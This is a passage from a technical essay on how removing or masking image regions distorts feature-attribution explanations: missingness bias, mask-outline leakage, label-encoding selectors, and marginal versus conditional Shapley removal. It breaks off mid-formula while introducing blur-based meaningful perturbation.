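Agreement between explanations isn't the same as accuracy, so the researchers also ran a top-k ablation test. This test removes the patches that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. A good explanation should change more of them than a bad one. For each network, they compared four rankings of the patches:

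- LIME's explanation of that network
- LIME's explanation of a network with the same architecture but different random starting values
- LIME's explanation of the other architecture
- a random ranking

On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the explanation from a copy trained from different starting values. ResNet-50's explanation and the random ranking changed few. Another explanation method, which adjusts a mask step by step until it finds a small region whose removal lowers the score, also did no better than random on ResNet-50.

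LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 may still have contained information. The test painted patches black, so if black squares anywhere were enough to change the label, even a perfect explanation might have been indistinguishable from a random one. Jain and colleagues favour this interpretation and say that the bias in the test outweighed the importance of the removed patches. Even so, someone using this method and this test at the time could not have told a good explanation of ResNet-50 from a random one.

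Retraining supports the view that unfamiliarity with masks was the cause. The researchers trained new copies of both networks on images with half the patches randomly removed, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for the transformer. The new ResNet-50 kept its original labels for much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation now did best in the ablation test. The transformer hardly changed. But the retrained ResNet-50 is a different network, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

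These results describe networks and training methods from 2022, and later work has found that the size of the effect depends heavily on both. Balasubramanian and Feizi found a much smaller effect in a ResNet-50 whose training pictures had included grey patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the effect in a vision transformer too, which labelled brain scans "healthy" with the tumour still in view. Later findings are more consistent about the difference between painting over patches and leaving them out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further photographs that transformers classify correctly with tokens missing and ResNet-50 gets wrong with the same parts masked. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a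 model that answers questions about pictures and can also answer without a picture. They removed the entire picture in several ways and measured how far the answers diverged from those to the question alone, where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.37 when the model's attention excluded the picture's tokens, 2.72 with a black picture and 3.27 with a grey one.

### Putting a number on the bias

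Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masks. Let $p_k$ be the share of unmasked images whose top label is class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of masked images. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the second set of shares from the first:

$$B = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

It is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each feature in the masked images is hidden independently with a chosen probability, so the result depends on that probability.

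Suppose a classifier predicts three classes equally often on complete images. With masks, it predicts the first class 80% of the time and the others 10% each. The bias is then

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{1/3} + 2 \times 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1/3} \approx 0.70 - 0.24 = 0.46 \text{ nats}.$$

Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who reported class entropy instead. When the unmasked predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the KL divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the class entropy of the masked predictions. In the example, $\ln 3$ is 1.10 and the entropy is 0.64, so the difference is again 0.46. When the classes aren't equally common to start with, the KL divergence is the better choice because it doesn't count the original imbalance as a fault.

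This bias measure has a serious weakness when a mask hides the entire image. Suppose 55% of images belong to one class and 45% to a second, and a classifier labels every complete image correctly. Once fully masked, all images look alike. An ideal predictor could then use only the class frequencies, so it would give the first class a probability of 0.55 every time, and its top label would always be the first class. This makes $q = (1, 0)$, and the bias is $\ln(1/0.55) \approx 0.60$ nats. The ideal predictor scores worse than the skewed classifier in the previous example, although it has made no avoidable mistake.

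The problem occurs even with partial masks. If the mask hides all the useful evidence in half the images and none in the other half, the ideal predictor labels the second half correctly and assigns every image in the first half to class one. It then predicts class one for 77.5% of the images and has a bias of 0.11 nats. A positive bias can therefore be a justified response to lost evidence, and the justified part tends to grow as the mask hides more. Kang and colleagues describe a drift towards the class shares in the training data, which would also raise the measure.

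The weakness comes from counting only the top label. With averaged probabilities instead, the ideal predictor would get 0.55 and 0.45 in both cases, and its bias would be zero. The bias would also be zero under any other mask whose position doesn't depend on the image, because an ideal predictor's probabilities average to the true class shares over all images.

The measure can also miss real distortions. If a mask makes a classifier call half the cats dogs and an equal number of dogs cats, the class shares stay the same and the bias is zero, even though many predictions are wrong. Because the KL measure detects only skew in the overall distribution of labels, a high value is most convincing alongside evidence that the decisive content was still visible. Sridhar and colleagues looked for such evidence in the brain scans, where the skew towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking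 the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour. Comparing removal methods on the same masks, as in the table above, also helps, because any skew justified by the lost content should be the same for all of them.

### Whether these reactions count as the model's behaviour

One objection to this criticism is that the classifier really does produce these outputs. If blacking out a region lowers the "flatworm" score from 9 to 3, that is a fact about the network, however strange the picture is.

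Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that when a model does worse on masked input, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the distribution shift is responsible. Hase and colleagues answer that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. A model familiar with masked input would have been trained differently, and would therefore be a different model.

Hase and colleagues still think that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are misleading, for another reason. People expect an attribution to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence for or against a class. On inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on things the data didn't determine, such as the random numbers from which training started and what they call the model's prior, the tendencies that its design and training settings give it before it sees any data. They call such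 explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its rating of a word, one replaces the word with a placeholder. The input is then the placeholder alone, whatever the word was, and the training examples never included such an input. Suppose the model gives "pleasant" a 0.8 probability of being positive. If it gives the placeholder 0.5, the word's attribution is +0.3. If a second copy, trained from different starting values, gives the placeholder 0.9, the attribution is −0.1, even though both copies rate every real word identically.

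The Shapley values of an image's regions add up to the model's score for the original image minus $v(\varnothing)$, its score for the fully masked image. If two networks both score a photograph 0.9, but score a plain grey picture 0.1 and 0.4, their Shapley values for the same regions add up to 0.8 and 0.5 respectively.

It is less certain how strongly chance affects such outputs in practice. Hase and colleagues tested only language models, and their claim about random starting values rests mainly on earlier findings that networks are sensitive to them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar evidence for vision, from 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images was 75.9%, with a spread of about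 0.1 percentage points, but their performance varied much more on images that differed from the training data. These were general tests of distribution shift and didn't involve removing features for an explanation.

The findings of Kang and colleagues suggest the opposite. If outputs on unfamiliar images tend towards the class proportions in the training data, then the data largely determines those outputs, and two copies of a network should tend towards the same answer. The "maze" and "crossword puzzle" labels also have a basis in the data, since ResNet-50 learned from real pictures of mazes and crosswords. So chance isn't needed to explain missingness bias. But even a bias shared by every copy of the network can mislead someone using an attribution map to learn how the network identifies flatworms, because the map will reflect what the network has learned about crosswords.

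Which view is right depends on what the user wants to know. If a classifier will have to process partly blacked-out documents, or frames from a camera with a damaged sensor, the user needs to know how it reacts to black rectangles, and masking with black measures that. Another user may want to know whether the classifier used the content of a region, such as a dog's snout. If the score falls by 6 when that region turns black, it doesn't follow that the snout contributed 6.

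## When the outline of the mask gives the answer away

A black or grey mask can also keep a score too high. Suppose the "sunglasses" logit is 9 for a photograph of a face wearing sunglasses, and 6 after someone paints over the sunglasses along their exact outline. The logit stays high because a sunglasses-shaped patch is good evidence of sunglasses. If the logit would be 2 without the sunglasses or the patch, the sunglasses contributed 7 points, but the measured drop is only 3. The other 4 points wrongly seem to come from the nose, the ears and the background.

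This is mask leakage, which occurs when the shape, size or position of a mask carries information about the class. Choosing a better colour doesn't prevent it, because even a neutral fill would leave a hole in the face whose edge traces the frames.

With a fixed mask, a constant fill keeps the hidden content from affecting the output. But when someone draws the mask around an object, its outline depends on the hidden content, so that content still affects the output. This can't happen if the mask is chosen without looking at the picture, as with Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square. LIME chooses at random which superpixels to hide, but their borders follow edges in the photograph, so a blacked-out band-aid can still look like a band-aid.

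### How much an outline is worth

Classifiers can respond strongly to shape alone. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) describes grey shapes without texture, optimised to maximise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Because the shapes were optimised for this purpose, they don't show how much information the outline of an ordinary mask gives a classifier.

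Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) provide a better measure in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They blacked out the main object either along its outline, as found by a segmentation program, or with a rectangle around it. They then tested ResNet-50 networks trained on different kinds of pictures.

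| Training pictures | Accuracy with object-shaped hole | Accuracy with black rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 42.2% | 32.9% |
| About four times as many ordinary photographs | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| Objects pasted onto random backgrounds | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| Photographs with object-shaped black holes | 70.9% | 36.8% |

A rectangle also hides some background, which accounts for part of the gap between the columns. The hidden background probably matters little in the third row, because that network had learned from pictures whose backgrounds were unrelated to the class. The network did barely better than chance when a rectangle covered the object, but scored 11 points higher when the mask followed the object's outline. Some of those points may come from slivers of the object that the segmentation program missed.

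With more training photographs, accuracy rose by almost 14 points for the object-shaped holes and by only 1 point for the rectangles. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more data may help networks learn to use shape. If so, masks that follow an object's outline may reveal more about the hidden object as classifiers improve.

### Breaking the mask into four

Switching from an outline to a rectangle changes how much of the picture is hidden as well as the shape of the hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for a cleaner comparison. They divide the effect of a mask into three parts: the loss of the content, the new colour in its place, and the shape of the mask. To isolate the shape, they ran the following test on ResNet-50:

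1. Take photographs that the network classifies correctly, each with a segmentation mask marking the pixels of the relevant object.
2. Cover the object and record the accuracy.
3. Cut the mask into four squares of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image each, and move each square to the opposite corner. The photograph itself stays as it was.
4. Cover the photograph with this broken mask and record the accuracy again.

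The broken mask has the same area and colour as the original one, but no longer the outline of the object. It usually also uncovers part of the object, so accuracy should rise for that reason alone. Let $V$ be the gain from seeing those parts and $s$ the gain that the outline gave in step 2. The difference between the two accuracies is then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{broken}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{object}} = V - s.$$

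The experiment doesn't measure $V$ separately. But the broken mask uncovers the same pixels with every removal method, so if $V$ is about equal for all of them, a smaller difference means more leakage. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 70% with one method and from 35% to 65% with another. The differences are 50 and 30 points, which suggests the outline added 20 points more to accuracy under the second method.

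Balasubramanian and Feizi compared black masking, grey masking and layer masking, which makes each layer of the network use only visible values. Averaged over all classes, the network's accuracy with layer masking was the lowest of the three when the mask covered the object and the highest when the mask was broken. The difference between these two accuracies was therefore largest with layer masking, and the network relied least on shape.

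The assumption about $V$ is open to doubt because black and grey also make it harder for the network to use whatever remains visible. That would lower their accuracy with a broken mask and shrink the difference even without leakage. The accuracy with the object covered is better evidence. Layer masking generally disturbs this ResNet-50 less than black or grey does, so we would expect it to give the highest accuracy there too. It gave the lowest, which would make sense if the outline helped the network when the mask was black or grey.

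The results varied by class. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes, the difference was much smaller with black or grey than with layer masking. The colours probably contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey, so the filled hole looks like the object. For T-shirts, the difference was sometimes negative, meaning the network did better with a T-shirt-shaped hole than with a broken mask that left parts of the T-shirt visible. In these classes, a researcher who covers the object and finds that the prediction stays the same would overestimate how much the network relies on the rest of the picture.

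The prairie grouse shows the opposite error. When a black mask covered the bird, ResNet-50 often labelled it a black grouse. Accuracy was very low, so the difference was larger than with layer masking. The wrong label depends on the mask being both black and bird-shaped. Breaking up the mask removes the bird shape but keeps the colour, so the test measures the effect of shape together with any effect of colour that depends on shape.

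Balasubramanian and Feizi found similar patterns in four other convolutional networks: Wide ResNet-50, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and DenseNet.

### When scattered squares mislead

A mask's shape can also suggest a class that has nothing to do with the photograph. As the previous section described, blacking out random patches hurt a ResNet-50's performance more than blacking out the most salient patches first. Mucsányi and colleagues take such a reversal as a sign that the mask may add information, in this case the look of a maze or crossword, as well as remove it.

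Results with differently shaped pieces support this explanation. When Balasubramanian and Feizi divided the images into about the same number of irregular superpixels and blacked them out at random, average accuracy was 0.347, nearly double the 0.181 for squares. Under layer masking, squares and superpixels gave similar accuracy, 0.577 and 0.542, so the squares hadn't removed more useful content. The same reversal between random and salient removal occurred in the four other networks.

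Dividing an image for LIME therefore involves a trade-off between square patches, which don't trace any object but together can look like a crossword, and superpixels, which avoid the grid but have borders that can reveal what they cover.

### Why training with grey patches is only a partial cure

Many modern training recipes cover parts of the pictures with grey patches to make the network more robust. A network trained this way is often shown grey areas unrelated to the label, so it learns to give them little weight. In a ResNet-50 that Balasubramanian and Feizi tested, this training removed the crossword effect, even for black patches. Average accuracy was 0.651 when patches were removed at random and 0.612 when the most salient ones were removed first, which is the expected order. In EfficientNet and MobileNet, which were also trained with grey patches, the order became normal for grey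 patches but stayed reversed for black ones.

These researchers repeated the broken-mask test on the retrained ResNet-50, and black and grey now matched layer masking in average accuracy. But layer masking still gave a slightly larger difference between the broken and intact masks, and black and grey still gave smaller differences for sunglasses and megaliths, so the network was apparently still using the outline.

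This makes sense because random patches are unrelated to the class, while the outline of a pair of sunglasses indicates sunglasses. A network learns in training to ignore useless cues and use informative ones, so covering whole objects during training would probably make the leakage worse. In the table above, the network trained on object-shaped holes reached 70.9% on such pictures, far more than any of the others.

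For some classes, the outline doesn't matter. A pizza or a crate often fills most of the picture, and a mask that covers nearly everything has a shape that could belong to many objects. All the removal methods gave low accuracy when they hid these objects. Grey did best once the mask was broken, because the network was used to grey and could use the visible parts.

### Boxes leak too

Covering a rectangle around the object hides its outline. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) uses both outline masks and boxes on videos, and notes that an outline mask spares the background but leaves the shape visible, while a box hides the shape but also removes some background. That background can matter. A researcher testing whether a network uses the nose and ears to recognise sunglasses has to leave those features visible, and a box may cover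 them. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle may itself resemble a class, such as "crate".

Filling the masked area with realistic content doesn't necessarily hide its outline either. According to *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025), the shape of the mask can bias programs that erase objects and fill the gap. The paper's proposed method counters this by enlarging or reshaping masks during training.

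A box also reveals roughly how large the object was. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against a black background, so it could not learn which backgrounds go with which classes. When they tested it on photographs where a box covered the object and left only the background, it reached about 23% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing. They attribute this to the size of the boxes.

Size can be an even stronger cue in medical images. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina that showed only the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They measured the chance that the network would score a random glaucoma image higher than a random healthy one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. The result was 0.78 with the disc cut out along its outline, and 0.64 for another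 network trained and tested with a box around the disc. When they slightly enlarged the cut-out in the glaucoma images only, the first network's result rose to 1.0, meaning it separated the two groups perfectly. The larger cut-out showed a little extra tissue, but the network probably relied on the cut-out's size. Doctors don't regard the size of the disc alone as a sign of glaucoma.

### Explainers that put the answer in the mask

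In all these cases the leakage is an accident. Some explanation methods reward it. They train one network, the selector, to choose which pixels of an image to keep, and another, the predictor, to name the class from the kept pixels. Once trained, the selector can explain a new image in a single step. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train the two networks together. Training maximises the average of

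$$\log q(y \mid \text{pixels in } S,\ \text{the rest masked}) - \lambda\,|S|,$$

where $S$ is the set of pixels the selector keeps, $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each kept pixel.

The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the image and encode the class in its choice of pixels. For handwritten digits, it could keep the top-left pixel for every 0, the pixel beside it for every 1, and so on. Those pixels are nearly always black, so their values are useless, but the predictor can learn which position stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under such a penalty keeps at most one pixel.

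This happened with a method called L2X, whose predictor recognised 96.0% of MNIST digits from a single pixel, almost as many as the 97.8% a network recognised from complete images. The researchers then gave the same pixels to another predictor, EVAL-X, which had been trained on images with pixels hidden at random. Because random masks are unrelated to the class, EVAL-X had not learned to infer the class from the mask, and its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. When the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same test, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A predictor retrained on the selector's own masks would have learned to infer the class from them again. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the same kind of leakage in tests that retrain a model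 after removing pixels.

Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, so the selector gains nothing by encoding the answer in the mask. On MNIST, its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X first almost every time.

Random masks don't prevent every kind of leakage, though. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in general terms. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which pixels it selected helps to predict the label, beyond what the values of those pixels reveal:

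$$P(y \mid \text{pixels in } S,\ S \text{ selected}) \neq P(y \mid \text{pixels in } S).$$

One of their examples has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ 90% of the time when $c$ is 0. An explanation shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. Someone who sees only the value of $a$, without knowing why it was chosen, can predict the label 70% of the time, because $a$ is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 50% of the time in the other half. Someone who knows the selection rule can infer $c$ and predict the label 90% of the time. The extra 20 points come from the selection, but the explanation never shows that $c$ mattered.

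Puli and colleagues built images in which the colour of the left half determined whether the upper or lower animal on the right set the label, "cat" or "dog". REAL-X, limited to selecting one of four patches, picked the animal that set the label in every image, so its explanations never showed the colour.

A milder form of this problem affects widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain one class at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that keeping only the features that favour a class can make that class look more likely than it is. They give the hypothetical example of a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital, whose notes say the patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

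## What it should mean for a feature to be absent

How much a black mask distorts a prediction depends on $F^*(x, M)$, the score the model would give if the region were absent, which has not yet been defined. Absence is easy to define in game theory, because a player either joins or stays out, and the game has a payoff for any group of players. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, it is much harder to define for a machine learning model.

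### Three definitions

Write $x_S$ for the visible part of the image and $X_M$ for the unknown content of the mask. In this notation, removal with a fixed fill $r$, such as black or grey, is

$$F_{\text{fixed}}(x, M) = f(x_S, r_M).$$

Marginal removal draws the hidden values from the data without regard to what is visible, and averages the model's output over many draws:

$$F_{\text{marg}}(x, M) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_M)\bigr].$$

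For images, this means cutting the same region out of randomly chosen photographs and pasting it into the gap.

Conditional removal also averages, but it weights each possible content by how likely it is given the visible part:

$$F_{\text{cond}}(x, M) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_M) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Marginal and conditional removal give the same result if the hidden and visible parts of the image are independent. If the model is also linear, filling the hidden part with average values gives that result too. Covert and colleagues observe that these two assumptions partly justify fixed fills. On this view, a grey mask is a crude version of conditional removal, but the parts of a photograph are not independent and a neural network is not linear.

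### Two features that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares marginal and conditional removal on an example with two features. The features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$. The model's scores for each set of visible features, with a fill of zero added to the comparison, are as follows.

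| Visible | Zero fill | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third row, where the second feature is visible and equals 1, and the model needs a value for the first. A zero fill sets it to 0. Marginal removal sets it to 0 or 1 equally often, for an average of 0.5. Conditional removal sets it to 1, because the two features always have the same value.

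A Shapley value averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. For the first feature, this gives

- zero fill: ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1
- marginal: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- conditional: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

and for the second,

- zero fill: ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- marginal: ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- conditional: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

For the same model and input, the attributions are therefore (1, 0) with zero fill, (0.5, 0) with marginal removal and (0.25, 0.25) with conditional removal. Zero fill explains why the output is 1 rather than the 0 that the input $(0, 0)$ would give. With a fill of 1, both attributions would be zero. Marginal removal measures how far setting each feature to 1 moves the output from its average of 0.5. Conditional removal measures how much knowing each feature's value helps an observer predict the output.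 Knowing only that the second feature is 1 is enough to predict the output perfectly, so the second feature gets the same attribution as the first.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.25 for the second feature as a mistake. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers a program receives as input. The properties may be linked, but anyone can change one number without changing the others. The formula for marginal removal gives exactly the expected output when the visible inputs are set to $x_S$ and the rest vary as they usually do. This holds whatever the reason for the correlation.

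SHAP's inventors defined it using conditional removal, but approximated this with marginal removal, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal should have been the definition, and that researchers trying to estimate the conditional distribution more accurately are therefore working on the wrong problem.

In experiments on linear models, marginal removal came closer than conditional removal to the true attribution of a feature, defined as the feature's weight times its distance from the average. But marginal removal computes this same formula for a linear model, so the result was more or less guaranteed.

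Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten measurements. Conditional removal still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They worry that in a fairness audit, an explanation could suggest that a model uses a sensitive attribute when it doesn't.

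### Inputs that cannot occur

The case for conditional removal starts with the unrealistic inputs that marginal removal creates. To score the first feature alone, marginal removal runs the model on $(1, 0)$ half the time, although that combination never occurs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with handwritten digits. Keeping some pixels of one digit and taking the rest from others produces a jumble of broken strokes. The "data manifold" is the set of inputs that can really occur, a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Mixtures like these lie outside it and are out-of-distribution.

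The two-feature example shows how much this can distort the attributions. Suppose another model also outputs $x_1$ on $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, but outputs 9 on $(1, 0)$. Training would never correct this, because $(1, 0)$ never occurs in the data. With only the first feature visible, marginal removal now gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the attributions become 2.5 and −2. Conditional removal still gives 0.25 and 0.25.

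Frye and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 10,000 data points of 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value, which made these points outliers. A detector learned to tell the two kinds apart perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal removal failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal failed because it mixes features from different points, which breaks the agreement between them and creates new outliers.

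This test has the same weakness as the one on linear models. Frye and colleagues based the right answer on how they had generated the data, which favours a method that follows the data. They also knew the exact conditional distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

In their other main experiment, they trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. Marginal removal gave sex no importance in the second version, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a false alarm when a method gives importance to a feature the model doesn't use, but Frye and colleagues see it as a way to catch a model that makes the same decisions using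 other features.

A better estimate or formula can't settle this. Let $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, which gives the same output as $f$ on every input that can occur. A method that runs models only on such inputs gets the same outputs from both, so it has to explain them in the same way. A method that credits only the features a model uses has to give all the credit to the first feature for $f$ and to the second for $g$. A method that relies only on a model's outputs therefore can't both keep to inputs that can occur and credit only the features the model uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this choice "a catch-22".

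### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Their first case is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a linear model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal removal. This makes sense, because changing a feature that the bank's model ignores won't help the applicant.

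In the second case, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a drug, and the model is only a tool for finding them. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The linear model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional removal spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40. Marginal removal did about as well when applied to a linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

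Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal removal suits most uses of explanation, since people usually want to understand the model. I would limit that conclusion to linear models like theirs, which apply the same weights to impossible inputs as to real ones, so marginal removal reveals those weights correctly. An image network may behave quite differently on a dog with a piece of car in its face than on real images, in which case marginal removal accurately describes behaviour that users will never encounter.

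Conditional removal has a stronger link to the data. If a classifier's probabilities are correct, averaging them over the possible hidden contents gives the correct probability of the class given the visible part alone. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the importance of each feature across those models matched its conditional Shapley value in a single model. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that outputs probabilities, conditional removal is the only method whose scores are consistent with the laws of probability for the real distribution of the data. They add that users who care more about how the model calculates its predictions may prefer another method.

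Some researchers have looked for a middle way. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect effect through other features. This is less useful for photographs, where pixels all result from the same scene and don't cause one another, so only the direct effect would remain. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that impossible inputs have a value of zero. In the two-feature example with a zero fill, only the complete input $(1, 1)$ has a value above zero, so the two features share the credit equally and the ignored feature gets credit again.

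Practice is still divided between conditional and marginal removal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as standard. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use marginal removal by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew every absent feature independently, which produces even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal removal.

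### A dog without a snout

Neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly correlated, so the definitions give very different results for images. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the snout alone, and only the snout is hidden. If 98% of the plausible ways to fill the gap show a snout and score 0.95, and the other 2% show something like a ball in front of the snout and score 0.45, conditional removal gives an average score of 0.94. That is only 0.01 lower than before, even though the classifier relies entirely on the snout.

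Marginal removal fills the gap with content from other images, such as carpet, sky or part of a car. The model's score will probably fall a long way, but some of the fall may come from the visible seam or the strange combination rather than from the loss of the feature. A black fill has the same problem.

"Absent" can mean either that the region's contents are unknown or that the region contains no snout. Conditional removal uses the first meaning, but it removes little information when the rest of the dog is visible, because a snout is easy to infer. The second meaning requires a picture of a dog with no snout, and such pictures are so rare that classifiers get little training in how to respond to them.

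Hiding many regions at once helps, because the snout can't be predicted when most of the dog is hidden too. But the credit then spreads to parts the classifier ignores. Suppose any one of ten regions of the dog is enough to reveal that a snout is present, which raises the score from an average of 0.15 to 0.95, and the rest of the picture reveals nothing. Whichever of the ten appears first gets credit for the whole gain of 0.8, so each has a conditional Shapley value of 0.08, and an ear gets as much credit as the snout.

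Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme version of this. One could estimate the conditional distribution by searching the data for examples that match the visible features exactly. If every feature value is unique, any single visible feature matches only the original example, so all features get equal credit. Patches of photographs are nearly always unique, so a patch of background would get as much credit as the snout. Accepting near matches avoids this, but in the diabetes data the attributions changed with how close a match had to be. For images, researchers need a model of what photographs look like, such as an inpainting program, and the explanation depends on that model as well as the classifier.

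### What an ideal method would do

The faults of black and grey masks suggest five requirements for a removal method:

1. The hidden content has no influence on the result.
2. The colour of a fill has no influence.
3. The outline of the mask has no influence, apart from determining which pixels stay visible.
4. The model never receives an input unlike its training data.
5. The model is the original one, with nothing retrained or altered.

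The census and diabetes examples add another property that many users expect, which is that features the model ignores get no credit.

| | Fixed fill | Marginal | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No effect of colour | No | Averaged over many fills | Yes |
| No effect of outline | No | No | Yes, if the mask's shape isn't a clue |
| Only familiar inputs | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
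| Original model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No credit for ignored features | Yes | Yes | No |

Conditional removal has to fill the gap without treating the mask's outline as a clue, as if the mask had landed there by chance. Otherwise, a program that fills a sunglasses-shaped hole could use the shape to put the sunglasses back, a problem called mask leakage.

In theory, exact conditional removal meets all five requirements, but it gives credit to features the model ignores. In practice, nobody has the exact distribution, and an estimate can leave seams, produce content that doesn't fit, or pick up the shape of the mask, so that it fails the second, third or fourth requirement.

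The fourth and fifth requirements, that the network stay unchanged and receive only familiar pictures, also conflict with removing the snout completely. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, and to meet both requirements, those values have to look like a natural part of the photograph. In the middle of a dog's face, that usually means another snout. Painting the region black avoids this but makes the input unfamiliar. Retraining on masked pictures makes the masks familiar but changes the model. Leaving the region out of the computation removes the need for a fill, but a convolutional network has to calculate differently to do so, and a transformer may not have been trained on images with patches missing.

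## Filling the gap with blurred or generated content

If a fill looked like a natural part of the photograph, a region could be removed without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of image or having to retrain it. Researchers have tried blurring the region, which keeps its colours but loses its detail, and replacing it with content generated to fit the surroundings.

### Blur and the smallest region that matters

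Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to alter images in ways that could plausibly occur in a photograph. They tried an average colour, random noise and blur, and used blur for most of their results. They also let an algorithm search for the important region instead of sliding a square across the picture. Their mask gives each pixel $u$ a value $m_u$ between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (untouched). If $\Phi(x; m)$ is the altered image and $f_c$ the probability of class $c$, the search minimises

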